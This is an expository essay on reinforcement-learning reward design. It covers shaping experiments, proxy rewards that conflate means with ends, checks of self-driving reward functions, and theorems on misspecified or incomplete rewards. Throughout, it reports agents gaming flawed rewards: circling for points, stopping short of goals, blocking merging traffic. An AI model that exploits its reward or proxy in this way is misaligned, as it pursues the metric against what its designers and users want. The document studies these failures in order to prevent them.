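The most obvious reward, a positive number when the animal was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Adding a second number for hungry states helped, but many rewards that also depended on thirst did better still. All the rewards that beat the best one based on hunger alone penalised thirst while the animal was hungry. The best penalty was 0.04, with a reward of −0.01 when the animal was only hungry and −0.05 when it was also thirsty. With larger penalties, the animals stayed well watered but spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

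A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps on average. At 0.04 a step, it is worth about 0.4 in reward to a hungry animal, nearly as much as the 0.5 for a step without hunger. The drink adds nothing to fitness in itself. Someone who read the table as a list of values would conclude that its author cared about thirst almost as much as hunger.

The other entries are just as hard to interpret. Thirst lowers the reward when the animal is hungry but doubles it when the animal has just eaten. The doubling may be arbitrary, since these cases were so rare that Singh and colleagues left them out of their analysis of thirst. The small negative numbers may partly serve to make the animals explore. Untried actions start with estimates close to zero, so they look better than familiar actions that have brought small negative rewards. Singh and colleagues suggest that the obvious reward did badly because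 it had no negative numbers to produce this effect.

In a second experiment, the animals found food by opening boxes, and in one condition no food appeared until halfway through their lives. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box attractive in itself. Animals trained on it spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, which did not improve their fitness, but they could feed themselves as soon as food appeared. Animals trained on the best fitness-based reward had to start learning then.

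These advantages depend on the learner's limits. Given unlimited time, the algorithm would eventually find the best policy for whatever reward it received, so there would be much less to gain from rewarding anything but fitness. Sorg, Singh and Lewis generalize the point in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, arguing that well-designed internal rewards can help a limited agent serve its designer's goals. So a designer may have good reason to publish weights that don't match anyone's priorities. But those weights suit a particular learner with a particular amount of time, and a better learner might do badly with them.

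### Means treated as ends

A potential-based reward rewards the agent for improving its position. A more common approach rewards the agent at every step for the position it holds. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two on a simulated humanoid robot and calls the second approach direct reward shaping. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small amount of direct reward shaping can lead to very bad results.

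They write r for the reward that expresses what people want for its own sake, and V* for the value of a state, which measures how good the future looks from there under the best policy. Precisely, V* is the expected total of all later rewards, each minus the best long-run average. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some β above 0 and up to 1. The constants c, which must be positive, and k only rescale and shift the reward. The number β is the degree of conflation. At 0.03, the proxy is 97 per cent what people want and 3 per cent how promising the situation is.

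Their example has three states, and the run never ends. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that earns 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of reaching an instrumental state, which earns −1. From there the agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which earns a large reward M and then returns it to the common state. The objective is to maximize the average reward per step.

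Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. Leaving the common state then takes 100 steps on average, so a full cycle lasts 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 a step. Setting the value of the common state to 0 gives these figures:

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy with β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 97.06 | 1.94 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.97 |

An agent trained on the proxy does best to stop one move short of the goal and stay there forever, because it earns 1.94 a step under the proxy by staying in the instrumental state and an average of 1.00 by completing the full cycle. Its true reward is then −1 a step, and no policy in this environment does worse. This happens even though the proxy barely changes the reward for the goal, which is still about fifty times the reward for the instrumental state. With these numbers, any β above about 0.02 has the same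 effect.

Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how slight the conflation is. For any minimum degree of conflation, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, the policy that maximises the proxy has the worst possible true average.

The same values would do no harm if used as potentials. Staying in the same state would add nothing, entering the instrumental state would add 97.06, moving on to the goal would add 1.97, and returning to the common state would subtract the combined 99.03.

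The result depends on two features of the environment. The states people really want are hard to revisit, and the agent can spend as long as it likes in states that are promising but unrewarding. A match that ends with a win but allows any number of kills has much the same structure.

Learning a reward from people's choices, like hand-written shaping, can conflate reward with long-term value. Someone comparing two short clips of behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. A learning method that assumes people judge only what happens within the clips then treats that promise as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people choose in this way between single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals the optimal value function, V*, up to a constant.

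They find a real case in earlier experiments with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment starts with resisting a compulsion for perhaps a minute and builds up to longer periods. A system that earned reward for each short success, but none after the patient was cured, might never move on to longer periods.

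The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for most learned rewards. Agents rewarded for means as well as ends can also still achieve excellent results, as OpenAI Five's victories show.

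## Checking a reward function before training

Testing a reward function by training an agent is expensive, and if the agent behaves badly, it can be hard to tell whether the reward was wrong or the agent learned it poorly. Knox and colleagues therefore propose eight checks on the reward function itself. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault: shaping without a safety guarantee, a ranking of outcomes that people would reject, too much tolerance for risk, or a loophole. The other four cover warning signs: missing outcomes, double counting, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

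Most of this needs no trained agent. The designer imagines a few complete runs in enough detail to add up their rewards.

### The order of outcomes

The designer picks two runs, one of which almost anyone would prefer, and checks that the preferred run has the higher return. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues compare staying parked with driving well until a crash halfway to the destination. Nearly everyone would rather the car stayed parked.

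In an example from Knox, a car earns +1 for each of four stretches of road and then −1 for crashing, for a total of 3. A parked car scores 0, so the reward function wrongly ranks crashing above staying parked. A penalty of 5 would correct the ranking for this drive, but a car that crashed after ten stretches would still score 5. The penalty has to exceed the most progress reward a car could collect before crashing.

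The reward function published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, has the same fault. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each extra km/h of speed, and it subtracts 2 when the car is completely in the wrong lane. The weight on collision damage is −0.00002. According to Knox and colleagues, damage runs from 0 to 1, so wrecking the car lowers the reward by only as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway at 60 km/h in the wrong lane scores 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, compared with 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for arriving safely at the same speed.

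A reward function can also fail because it penalises waiting too heavily. One from 2020 subtracts 50 for a crash, but it penalises the car at every step for driving below the desired speed. Knox and colleagues estimate that a parked car scores −3,711 by the time limit, while a car that crashes scores 175. To make crashing score lower than parking by changing only the crash penalty, the designer would have to raise it from 50 to more than 3,900.

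The same kind of comparison can expose loopholes. The designer takes a run that contains some unwanted behaviour, removes only that behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the original run scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole. This test would have exposed the flaw in Randløv and Alstrøm's reward function, which led a simulated bicycle to ride in circles, before any training.

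### How much risk the numbers allow

A reward function can rank certain outcomes correctly and still rank gambles badly. Suppose arriving safely scores 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. If one trip in ten ends in a crash, the expected return of driving is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Driving therefore ranks above staying parked, though most people would refuse to take that risk.

To find where the ranking changes, take three outcomes, with A worse than B and B worse than C. The indifference point is the probability p that satisfies

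G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

where G is the return. At this probability of success, the gamble between C and A has the same expected return as B for certain. Solving for p gives

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A))

In the example, p = 50/60, or about 0.83, so the reward function ranks driving above parking whenever fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. A designer who would tolerate at most one crash in 10,000 trips would need a penalty of 99,990.

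The method also works for other tasks. B should be an outcome the agent can be sure of achieving, often by doing nothing, while A and C are the bad and good outcomes of a risky alternative. For example, a game-playing agent might choose between finishing a level immediately and going after more points at the risk of running out of time.

Because most people find a probability like 0.83 hard to interpret, Knox and colleagues convert it into kilometres per crash. One of their cases is the intersection reward quoted earlier (−0.01 per step, −10 for a collision, +1 for getting across). Each step lasts 0.2 seconds. They assume a safe crossing takes four seconds and a waiting car reaches the time limit after 20 seconds.

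| Outcome | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 20 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 | −10 − 0.1 = −10.1 |
| Waits until time runs out | 100 | −1 |

The indifference point is (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, or about 5.06 safe crossings per crash. Adding the half crossing before the crash gives 5.56 crossings of about 20 metres each, or 0.11 km per crash. Under this reward function, any car that drives farther than that between crashes ranks above a car that waits.

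Human drivers crash far less often. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) cite a rate of one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco, which they treat as a demanding setting. That distance is about 1.24 million crossings, and each safe crossing earns 1.8 more than waiting, so the crash penalty would have to be about 2.2 million instead of 10 to require that level of safety. This target is probably too strict for a reward that covers only intersections, where driving is more dangerous per kilometre than average. Clipping would make even a penalty that large useless, as Knox also warns.

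The time limit also affects the result. With the 60-second limit that the same researchers used where the view was blocked, waiting would score −3. If nothing else changed, driving would rank above waiting even with a crash about every 47 metres.

### Nineteen driving papers

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten of these closely, usually with help from the authors, because only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a run.

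The 13 papers that used shaping rewarded behaviour such as overtaking or staying in the centre of the lane, and penalised behaviour such as changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also penalises a car that moves over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Of the ten papers examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight separated it from the rest of the reward or discussed its safety.

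Crashing and parking could be compared under nine of the ten reward functions. In the tenth task, a collision seemed impossible. Seven of the nine ranked crashing above parking, although one of the seven was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet real-world safety standards.

The other two were the intersection reward and one for driving through crowds, which allowed about one crash per kilometre. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash by multiplying that age group's usual rate by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions allowed crashes 2,000 times as often as that. The calculations involve guesses about speeds and route lengths, and the human figures cover only crashes reported to the police, but these problems are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

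The trained cars may still have driven well even though the reward fails the check. A safe arrival scores twice as much as a halfway crash under the CARLA reward, so an agent that can arrive safely scores highest by doing so. The low penalty matters more when safe driving is impossible or when the agent can gain something by taking a risk. For instance, people sometimes decide not to drive in severe weather, but the CARLA reward would give a car no incentive to stay at home.

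### Penalties that keep the car parked

Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low. An untrained agent crashes often, so a heavy penalty may teach it to stay still, after which it gets no more practice at driving.

Cornelisse and colleagues describe how an agent can learn to avoid actions such as accelerating. An agent acting at random is much more likely to hit a road edge than to reach its goal, so most of its early experience is negative and its estimates of future return become too pessimistic. To prevent this, they suggest making the agent explore more. Another option is to remove the agent from the simulation after a crash without any penalty, so that it loses only the chance to reach the goal.

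Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start training with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or can use explicit shaping. The penalty that best helps an agent learn depends on how well it currently drives, but the risk that people find acceptable does not. A designer could therefore set the true penalty from the acceptable risk, start training with a lower penalty as a temporary shaping reward, and raise it to the true value as the agent improves. Knox and colleagues left it to others to show that this works in practice.

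Reward terms other than crash penalties can also lead agents to stay still. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) examines Roach, a popular driving system whose reward adds up terms for speed, position and heading. Since the desired speed at a red light is zero, a stationary car earns the full speed reward there. Some agents learned to wait at green lights until the lights turned red. When Jaeger and colleagues quadrupled the experience used in each update, the agent did not drive at all on many routes, because it could earn good position and heading rewards without moving. Its score on a driving benchmark fell from 34 to 2 out of 100.

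A designer should therefore also check that staying parked scores well below arriving. *SceneFactory* (2026) penalizes waiting directly, by 0.05 for each step in which the car moves slower than one metre per second. If the other reward terms are ignored, 120 slow steps lower the score as much as a collision, which has a penalty of 6. A penalty like this lowers the score for staying parked, so it also makes crashing a relatively better option.

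### Driving rewards since 2025

Several recent driving papers describe their rewards in enough detail for the same arithmetic. Jaeger and colleagues replaced Roach's many terms with a simpler reward, the percentage of the route that the car completes in each step. Minor violations such as speeding reduce this percentage. A collision ends the run and subtracts 1, so a car that crashes halfway scores 49, while one that stays parked scores 0. They kept the deduction small so that training would not penalise the agent for starting to drive.

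The resulting system scored 64 on the benchmark, compared with 22 for Roach. Much of the gain came from training on 30 times as much experience as earlier work used, which the simpler reward made practical. But the benchmark multiplies route completion by a factor that falls with each violation, so a parked car scores 0 there as well, and a good score can't show whether the system would stay parked when it should.

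Cornelisse and colleagues give a car 1 point for reaching its goal and subtract 0.75 for each collision. A car that crashes and never arrives scores less than a parked one, as it should. However, cars can continue after a crash, so one that crashes once and then arrives scores 0.25, more than a parked car. The trained agents still reached 99.8 per cent of their goals in new scenes, with collisions and off-road driving together below 0.8 per cent. They crashed about once every 30 minutes, far more often than people but much less often than earlier agents of this kind.

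Two other papers use large rewards for arrival. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for arriving and −50 for a collision at an intersection. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Driving off the road gives −15, the same as hitting a pedestrian.

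| Reward | Safe arrival | Crash | Parked | Crash risk at which driving and parking tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route completion, crash halfway | 100 | 49 | 0 | None, since even a certain crash ranks higher |
| Goal reward, crash without arrival | 1 | −0.75 | 0 | 57% |
| Intersection | 100 | −50 | 0 | 67% |
| Urban driving, hitting a vehicle | 25 | −10 | 0 | 71% |
| Urban driving, hitting a pedestrian | 25 | −15 | 0 | 63% |

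The last three rows leave out the smaller rewards given at each step, which would change the exact figures. For example, the intersection reward also subtracts the square of the distance to the destination, which lowers the score for waiting even further.

Whether these results are a problem depends on what the agents are for. Cornelisse and colleagues wanted simulated traffic for testing other vehicles, and simulated crashes hurt nobody. A reward for a car with passengers would have to meet a much stricter standard. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) makes some of its agents reckless on purpose. Each agent earns 0.25 per waypoint and gets a collision penalty of C(1 + 0.1v), where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, an agent with C = 0.5 loses 1 for a collision, the value of four waypoints, while an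 agent with C = 0 loses nothing. The random values of C give the simulation a varied set of drivers.

### Missing and double-counted outcomes

The designer should also check whether the reward function leaves out any outcomes that matter, since omitting one has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience and effects on the world outside the car. The intersection reward covers only time, collisions and arrival.

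Double counting is harder to spot because each row can look reasonable by itself. Suppose a reward function penalises both collisions and repair costs. Both penalties cover damage to the car, but the designer can't just remove one, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs to the car, then dropping the repairs part. OpenAI Five's designers dealt with a similar overlap by giving kills a negative weight.

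Driving rewards can easily count the same danger more than once. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for keeping a safe gap, penalties when a collision is imminent, and bonuses for every step without a collision. A designer who combined all three with a collision penalty would count much the same danger four times. A parked car would also receive the bonus at every step.

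### Scoring a reward against a person's rankings

These checks show whether a reward function has a particular fault, but a designer may need to choose between several imperfect ones. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this purpose, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of runs, or of gambles between runs, and says which is better. The designer then ranks the same pairs by expected return and calculates

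(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Here P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

The earlier returns were 10 for arriving, 0 for parking and −50 for crashing. Adding the gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a crash gives four options, which make six pairs. The reward function orders five of these pairs as a sensible person would, but it ranks the gamble above parking, so its score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

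That one disagreement is the most important fact about the reward function, yet the coefficient gives every pair the same weight. Leaving out the gamble would raise the score to a perfect 1. The score therefore depends heavily on which runs people compare, and Muslimani and colleagues recommend including runs with clearly different kinds of behaviour. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score as long as the runs in each pair start the same way.

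In a test of the coefficient, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners saw a ranking of 12 runs from a smaller version of the Hungry Thirsty grid, then chose between pairs of reward functions. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that reward function performed better. Participants chose correctly 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions and the ranked runs, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95 per cent when they saw a chart of the two rankings as well.

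The coefficient also cut the average time for the task from 661 to 334 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant, and these times excluded ranking the runs. The ranking came from the task's true measure of success, so it contained no human mistakes. An expert's ranking might be less reliable.

In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20 per cent if not. Both figures are rough, because one group had six people and the other had five. Agents trained on the task's standard reward landed successfully every time. Seeing the coefficient did not save much work, as participants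 adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a smooth approximation of the coefficient, which lets a computer adjust the weights. On Lunar Lander, this method reached 70 per cent, about the same as the people who had seen the coefficient. They also tried it in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, using comparisons that favoured timid driving. The method raised the collision penalty from the default of 0.5 to 2.4 and cut the reward for overtaking from 0.5 to zero. The trained cars had fewer collisions and finished lower in the race.

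Other researchers can use the coefficient to compare reward functions. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which shares two authors with the original paper, uses it to measure how closely learned rewards match a known one. Most real tasks have no known reward to compare with, so the coefficient can be no more reliable than the human rankings used to compute it.

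## What wrong weights do in training

A reward function can pass all these checks and still have weights that are somewhat wrong. How much this matters depends on the size of the error and on how far the agent can exploit it. A short calculation shows how the two combine.

### A limit on the loss

Let w be the weights the designer intended and v the weights in the reward function. Write μ* for the expected outcome counts of the best policy under w, and μ̂ for those of the policy that training on v produces. Judged by the intended weights, the loss is

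loss = w · μ* − w · μ̂ = w · (μ* − μ̂)

If training works perfectly, no policy has a higher return under v than the trained one, so v · (μ* − μ̂) is zero or negative. Subtracting it can't lower the right-hand side, which gives

loss ≤ (w − v) · (μ* − μ̂)

The designer multiplies the error in each weight by the difference between the two policies in that outcome, then adds up the results. An error adds nothing to the sum if both policies produce the same amount of the outcome. If training falls short of the best return under v, the designer must also add the shortfall to the right-hand side.

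Suppose the designer of the invented battle game meant a win to be worth 600 kills but wrote 500. At 600, policy B (5 kills, 900 points of damage, 60 per cent wins) returns 374 and policy C (40 kills, 300 points, 55 per cent) returns 373. At 500 they return 314 and 318, so training picks C. By the intended weights, that choice loses 1, the value of a single kill. The loss can't exceed the error in the weight times the difference in win rates, which here is 100 × 0.05 = 5. Two policies can't differ by more than one win per match, so this error could never reduce the intended return by more than 100 per match, however capable the agent.

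A far smaller error can do more damage if the agent can repeat the outcome. Suppose the agent can either destroy the enemy base with one blow, which ends the match and earns 10, or hit a practice target at every step for as long as it likes. The designer considers the target worthless but gave it a weight of 0.02 to help early training. With γ = 0.99, hitting the target forever amounts to 100 hits after discounting, worth 2, so the agent finishes the match. With γ = 0.999, it amounts to 1,000 hits, worth 20, so the agent keeps hitting the target and never wins. The limit on the loss is then 20, and the actual loss is 10, the full value of winning. With neither discounting nor a time limit, any positive weight on the target would have the same effect. The boat in CoastRunners had a similar choice, since it could keep hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race.

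Omitting an outcome from the reward function creates an error equal to the outcome's full intended weight. Suppose the designer values a win at 100 and each of the agent's own fighters at 1, but the reward function omits fighters. One policy wins 60 per cent of matches and loses 2 fighters in each, while another wins 61 per cent and loses 30. Training selects the second because it wins more often, although its intended value is 31 and the first policy's is 58. The difference of 27 is just below the limit of 28, which is the missing weight of 1 multiplied by the 28 additional fighters lost per match.

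### Small compared with what

In the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, the proxy reward for the instrumental state was wrong by 2.94, a small error compared with the reward of 100 for reaching the goal. But the agent can reach the goal so rarely that even the best policy averages only 0.97 a step. The loss could be at most 2.91 a step and was actually 1.97, about twice what the best policy earns.

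Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, explains the same example with a picture. Each policy spends some share of its time in each state, and the possible shares form a triangle. The triangle is nearly flat because no policy can visit the goal often. The reward points in some direction, and training picks the corner farthest in that direction. Because the triangle is so flat, a slight tilt in the reward's direction is enough to change which corner training picks.

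The size of an error in a weight means little unless we know how much reward the agent can collect. *STARC* (2023), a method for measuring differences between reward functions, therefore measures them by how much reward might be lost relative to the total available. It criticises an earlier measure, EPIC, for giving no guarantee about this relative loss.

The limit also depends on μ̂, which the designer learns only by training. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) shows how comparing rewards without training an agent can mislead. It introduced EPIC, which compares two reward functions on a sample of behaviour and gives a distance between 0 and 1. In a simulated maze, on a sample of random behaviour, a reward nicknamed Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward and a learned reward was 0.036 from it, so a designer who looked only at that sample would have picked Mirage. But the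 agent trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for the learned reward and −5.2 for the true one. When the sample mixed random and expert behaviour, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

### Nine flawed reward functions

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the main early experiment on such errors in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on each, and scored the agents on a separate "true" reward. To vary the agents' capability, they changed the number of network parameters by two to four orders of magnitude.

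Pan and colleagues describe three kinds of error in proxy rewards. Suppose a city wants short commutes and little acceleration, to save fuel. A reward that penalises acceleration too lightly is misweighted. A reward for average speed instead of short commutes uses the wrong measure, which they call an ontological error. A reward based only on highway traffic has the wrong scope, and may push congestion onto local streets.

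| Task | Error | Kind | True reward fell with larger networks | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Health penalised too little | Misweighting | No | No |
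| Epidemic policy | Political cost ignored | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Smooth movement given too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting added | Measure | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Medical risk in place of cost | Measure | Yes | No |

The two misweighted traffic rewards each penalise one unwanted thing too lightly, but only the one for lane changes did worse as networks grew. At a certain size, the proxy reward rose quickly and the true reward abruptly dropped. Given the limit on the loss, larger networks may have found a policy with many more lane changes, but no policy that gained much by accelerating more. Pan and colleagues don't report the counts needed to check this.

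Their later labels make the contrast less clear. One of them compared the trained policies' true rewards to label each policy acceptable or problematic, leaving out the unclear cases. For the misweighted reward on a road that narrows from four lanes to one, 9 of 12 policies were problematic. For the one on a merging road, presumably the acceleration case, 7 of 10 were. The results are compatible, because policies can be problematic even when larger networks do no worse than smaller ones, but the "no" in the table doesn't mean that every policy drove well.

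In the epidemic simulation, giving health too little weight did no harm, but leaving out political cost did. The larger networks imposed restrictions early, before the public could see many people in hospital. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but a real government might have faced unrest. Pan and colleagues class this omission as a wrong measure, though leaving a term out is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

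When the reward was based on average speed instead of commute time, smaller networks let the controlled cars merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped them on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the average commute got longer because passengers in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

The result in the insulin case depends on whose values define the true reward. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who can't easily afford treatment, and priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, preventing one visit is worth about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, though a richer patient might still consider it an improvement.

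In most of these tasks, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even where training on the proxy did harm. The correlation was weaker for trained agents than for agents early in training, but it was often still high. A designer who checked that the two scores rose and fell together could have missed the problem.

Training time also mattered. When smooth movement had too little weight in the Atari game, the true reward did not drop as networks grew, but it rose and then fell with longer training.

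### Why the change can be sudden

In the invented game, longer training produced policy C, which had a higher return than A. A larger network also makes new policies available. A policy's high return under the flawed weights has no effect until the agent can learn that policy. Training may then shift to it entirely, and the outcome counts change abruptly. There may be no sign of this shift in the earlier scores.

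Karwowski, Bai and colleagues show in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a growing error in the reward can cause the same kind of jump. They treat each reward as a direction and the error as the angle between the proxy and the true reward. As the angle grows, the policy stays the same until the angle passes a critical value, then changes abruptly.

They measured how often this hurts in small artificial worlds, including grids of up to 14 squares a side, randomly generated environments and branching trees. For each world they drew a true reward and a second random reward, and mixed the two in varying proportions to make proxies. In 19.3 per cent of experiments, optimising the proxy harder eventually lowered the true reward. In the rest, the hardest optimisation gave the best true reward. Drops were milder for agents with short horizons, as the practice-target example suggests.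 These proxies were random mixtures, though, and a designer's mistakes are unlikely to be random.

### When an outcome is missing altogether

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the best-known theorem about reward functions that omit things people value. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Each attribute has a minimum level, and increasing any of them uses up limited resources. The robot's proxy reward covers only some of the attributes, and the robot increases that reward without limit.

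If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward function ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources for something it earns reward for, and score higher.

They illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, but reward only the first two. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As it moves resources evenly from the last two to the first two, the total rises to 20, with 5 of each, so the designers would see only improvement up to that point. The total then falls, reaching 14.1 when diversity and well-being are at zero.

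Pushing an omitted attribute to its floor is not always disastrous, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which it can be. Roughly, no attribute can rise or fall without limit while overall value stays above a fixed level. They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and any level of value, optimisation ends below that level when the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

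The theorem depends heavily on the last clause. A reviewer, in NeurIPS's reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), restated the theorem as saying roughly that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. The recommendation example has no such region. Negative amounts also use up resources, because their squares are positive, so the system gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero, and the total never falls below 14.1.

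*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Their total value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An agent rewarded only for happiness ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Total value falls if the agent started with 3 units of each, but rises if it started with 2 of each. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would reduce it to that level to gain another 0.07 units of happiness, and the total would be −5.7.

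Neth also objects that the condition rules out any measure of value with a worst possible level, even though proxies can fail under such measures too. He suggests a simpler test. Optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are now if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. In his example, the start with 3 of each meets this test and the start with 2 of each does not. For a missing row, a designer can likewise ask whether the rewarded outcomes could make up for the missing one falling as low as it can go.

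The theorem also assumes that the attributes compete for resources, but some outcomes left out of the reward function help bring about the rewarded ones. In the battle game, for example, keeping the agent's fighters alive usually helps it achieve the rewarded outcomes.

### When only the proportions are wrong

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask whether it is enough for a reward function to include every outcome people value. In their model, the proxy rises with each of these outcomes but trades them off at different rates than people would. Optimizing it leads to a state where no outcome can improve unless another gets worse. But optimizing some proxy of this kind can lead to any such state, including the one people like least.

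Their example is a restaurant run by an agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Suppose each runs from 0 to 10, the two squares can't add up to more than 100, and the owner values both equally. The loss then depends on the relative weight as follows:

| Weight on meals, with satisfaction at 1 | Meals | Satisfaction | Loss to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 |
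| 1.1 | 7.40 | 6.73 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.95 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 1, with satisfaction at 0 | 10 | 0 | 29% |

With a smooth curve like this, a 10 per cent error hardly matters and doubling a weight lowers the result by 5 per cent. Errors can do more harm with other shapes. Cross and colleagues draw a diamond-shaped set of possibilities in which the wrong rates lead to the worst possible outcome, though they consider such shapes not very natural. Their proxies can also be any increasing function, so they can select states that no weighted sum would. They prove that harmful proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

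Under a looser standard of closeness, the proxy only has to agree with people's values in most cases. Suppose an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible combined settings. Its proxy matches the operators' values on three settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. Agreement in 75 per cent of cases does not prevent the crash, because an optimiser chooses the setting with the highest score.

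A stricter standard, that the proxy differ from the true value by at most ε in every state, does work. The argument behind the limit on the loss shows that optimising such a proxy gives a result at most 2ε below the best achievable true value. *When Is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, accepts that a condition of this kind excludes the worst proxies, but doubts that anyone could guarantee it in every state.

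### How brittle are reward functions?

The idea that small errors grow under optimisation goes back at least to 2009, when Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. If one part of it is left out, such as the dislike of boredom, a powerful optimiser might produce a future that repeats one experience endlessly. Sceptics of this idea point to OpenAI Five, which beat good amateur players while a bug gave its heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25.

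The bug is weaker evidence than it looks, because a hero reaches level 25 at most once in a game, and only if the game lasts long enough. The loss from the mistake is therefore at most the penalty multiplied by the difference in how often the two policies reach that level. A bug that gave a small reward for something heroes could do every second would have been a much harder test. The designers also wanted only to win, and winning had its own row in the reward table, so OpenAI Five can't show what happens when a reward function omits something its designers value.

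The fragility argument also has gaps. Its theorems mostly concern unlimited optimisation, and some show only that a bad proxy exists. Harm was common in the experiments but far from universal. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies caused no drop in true reward with larger networks, and most of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments had no drop either.

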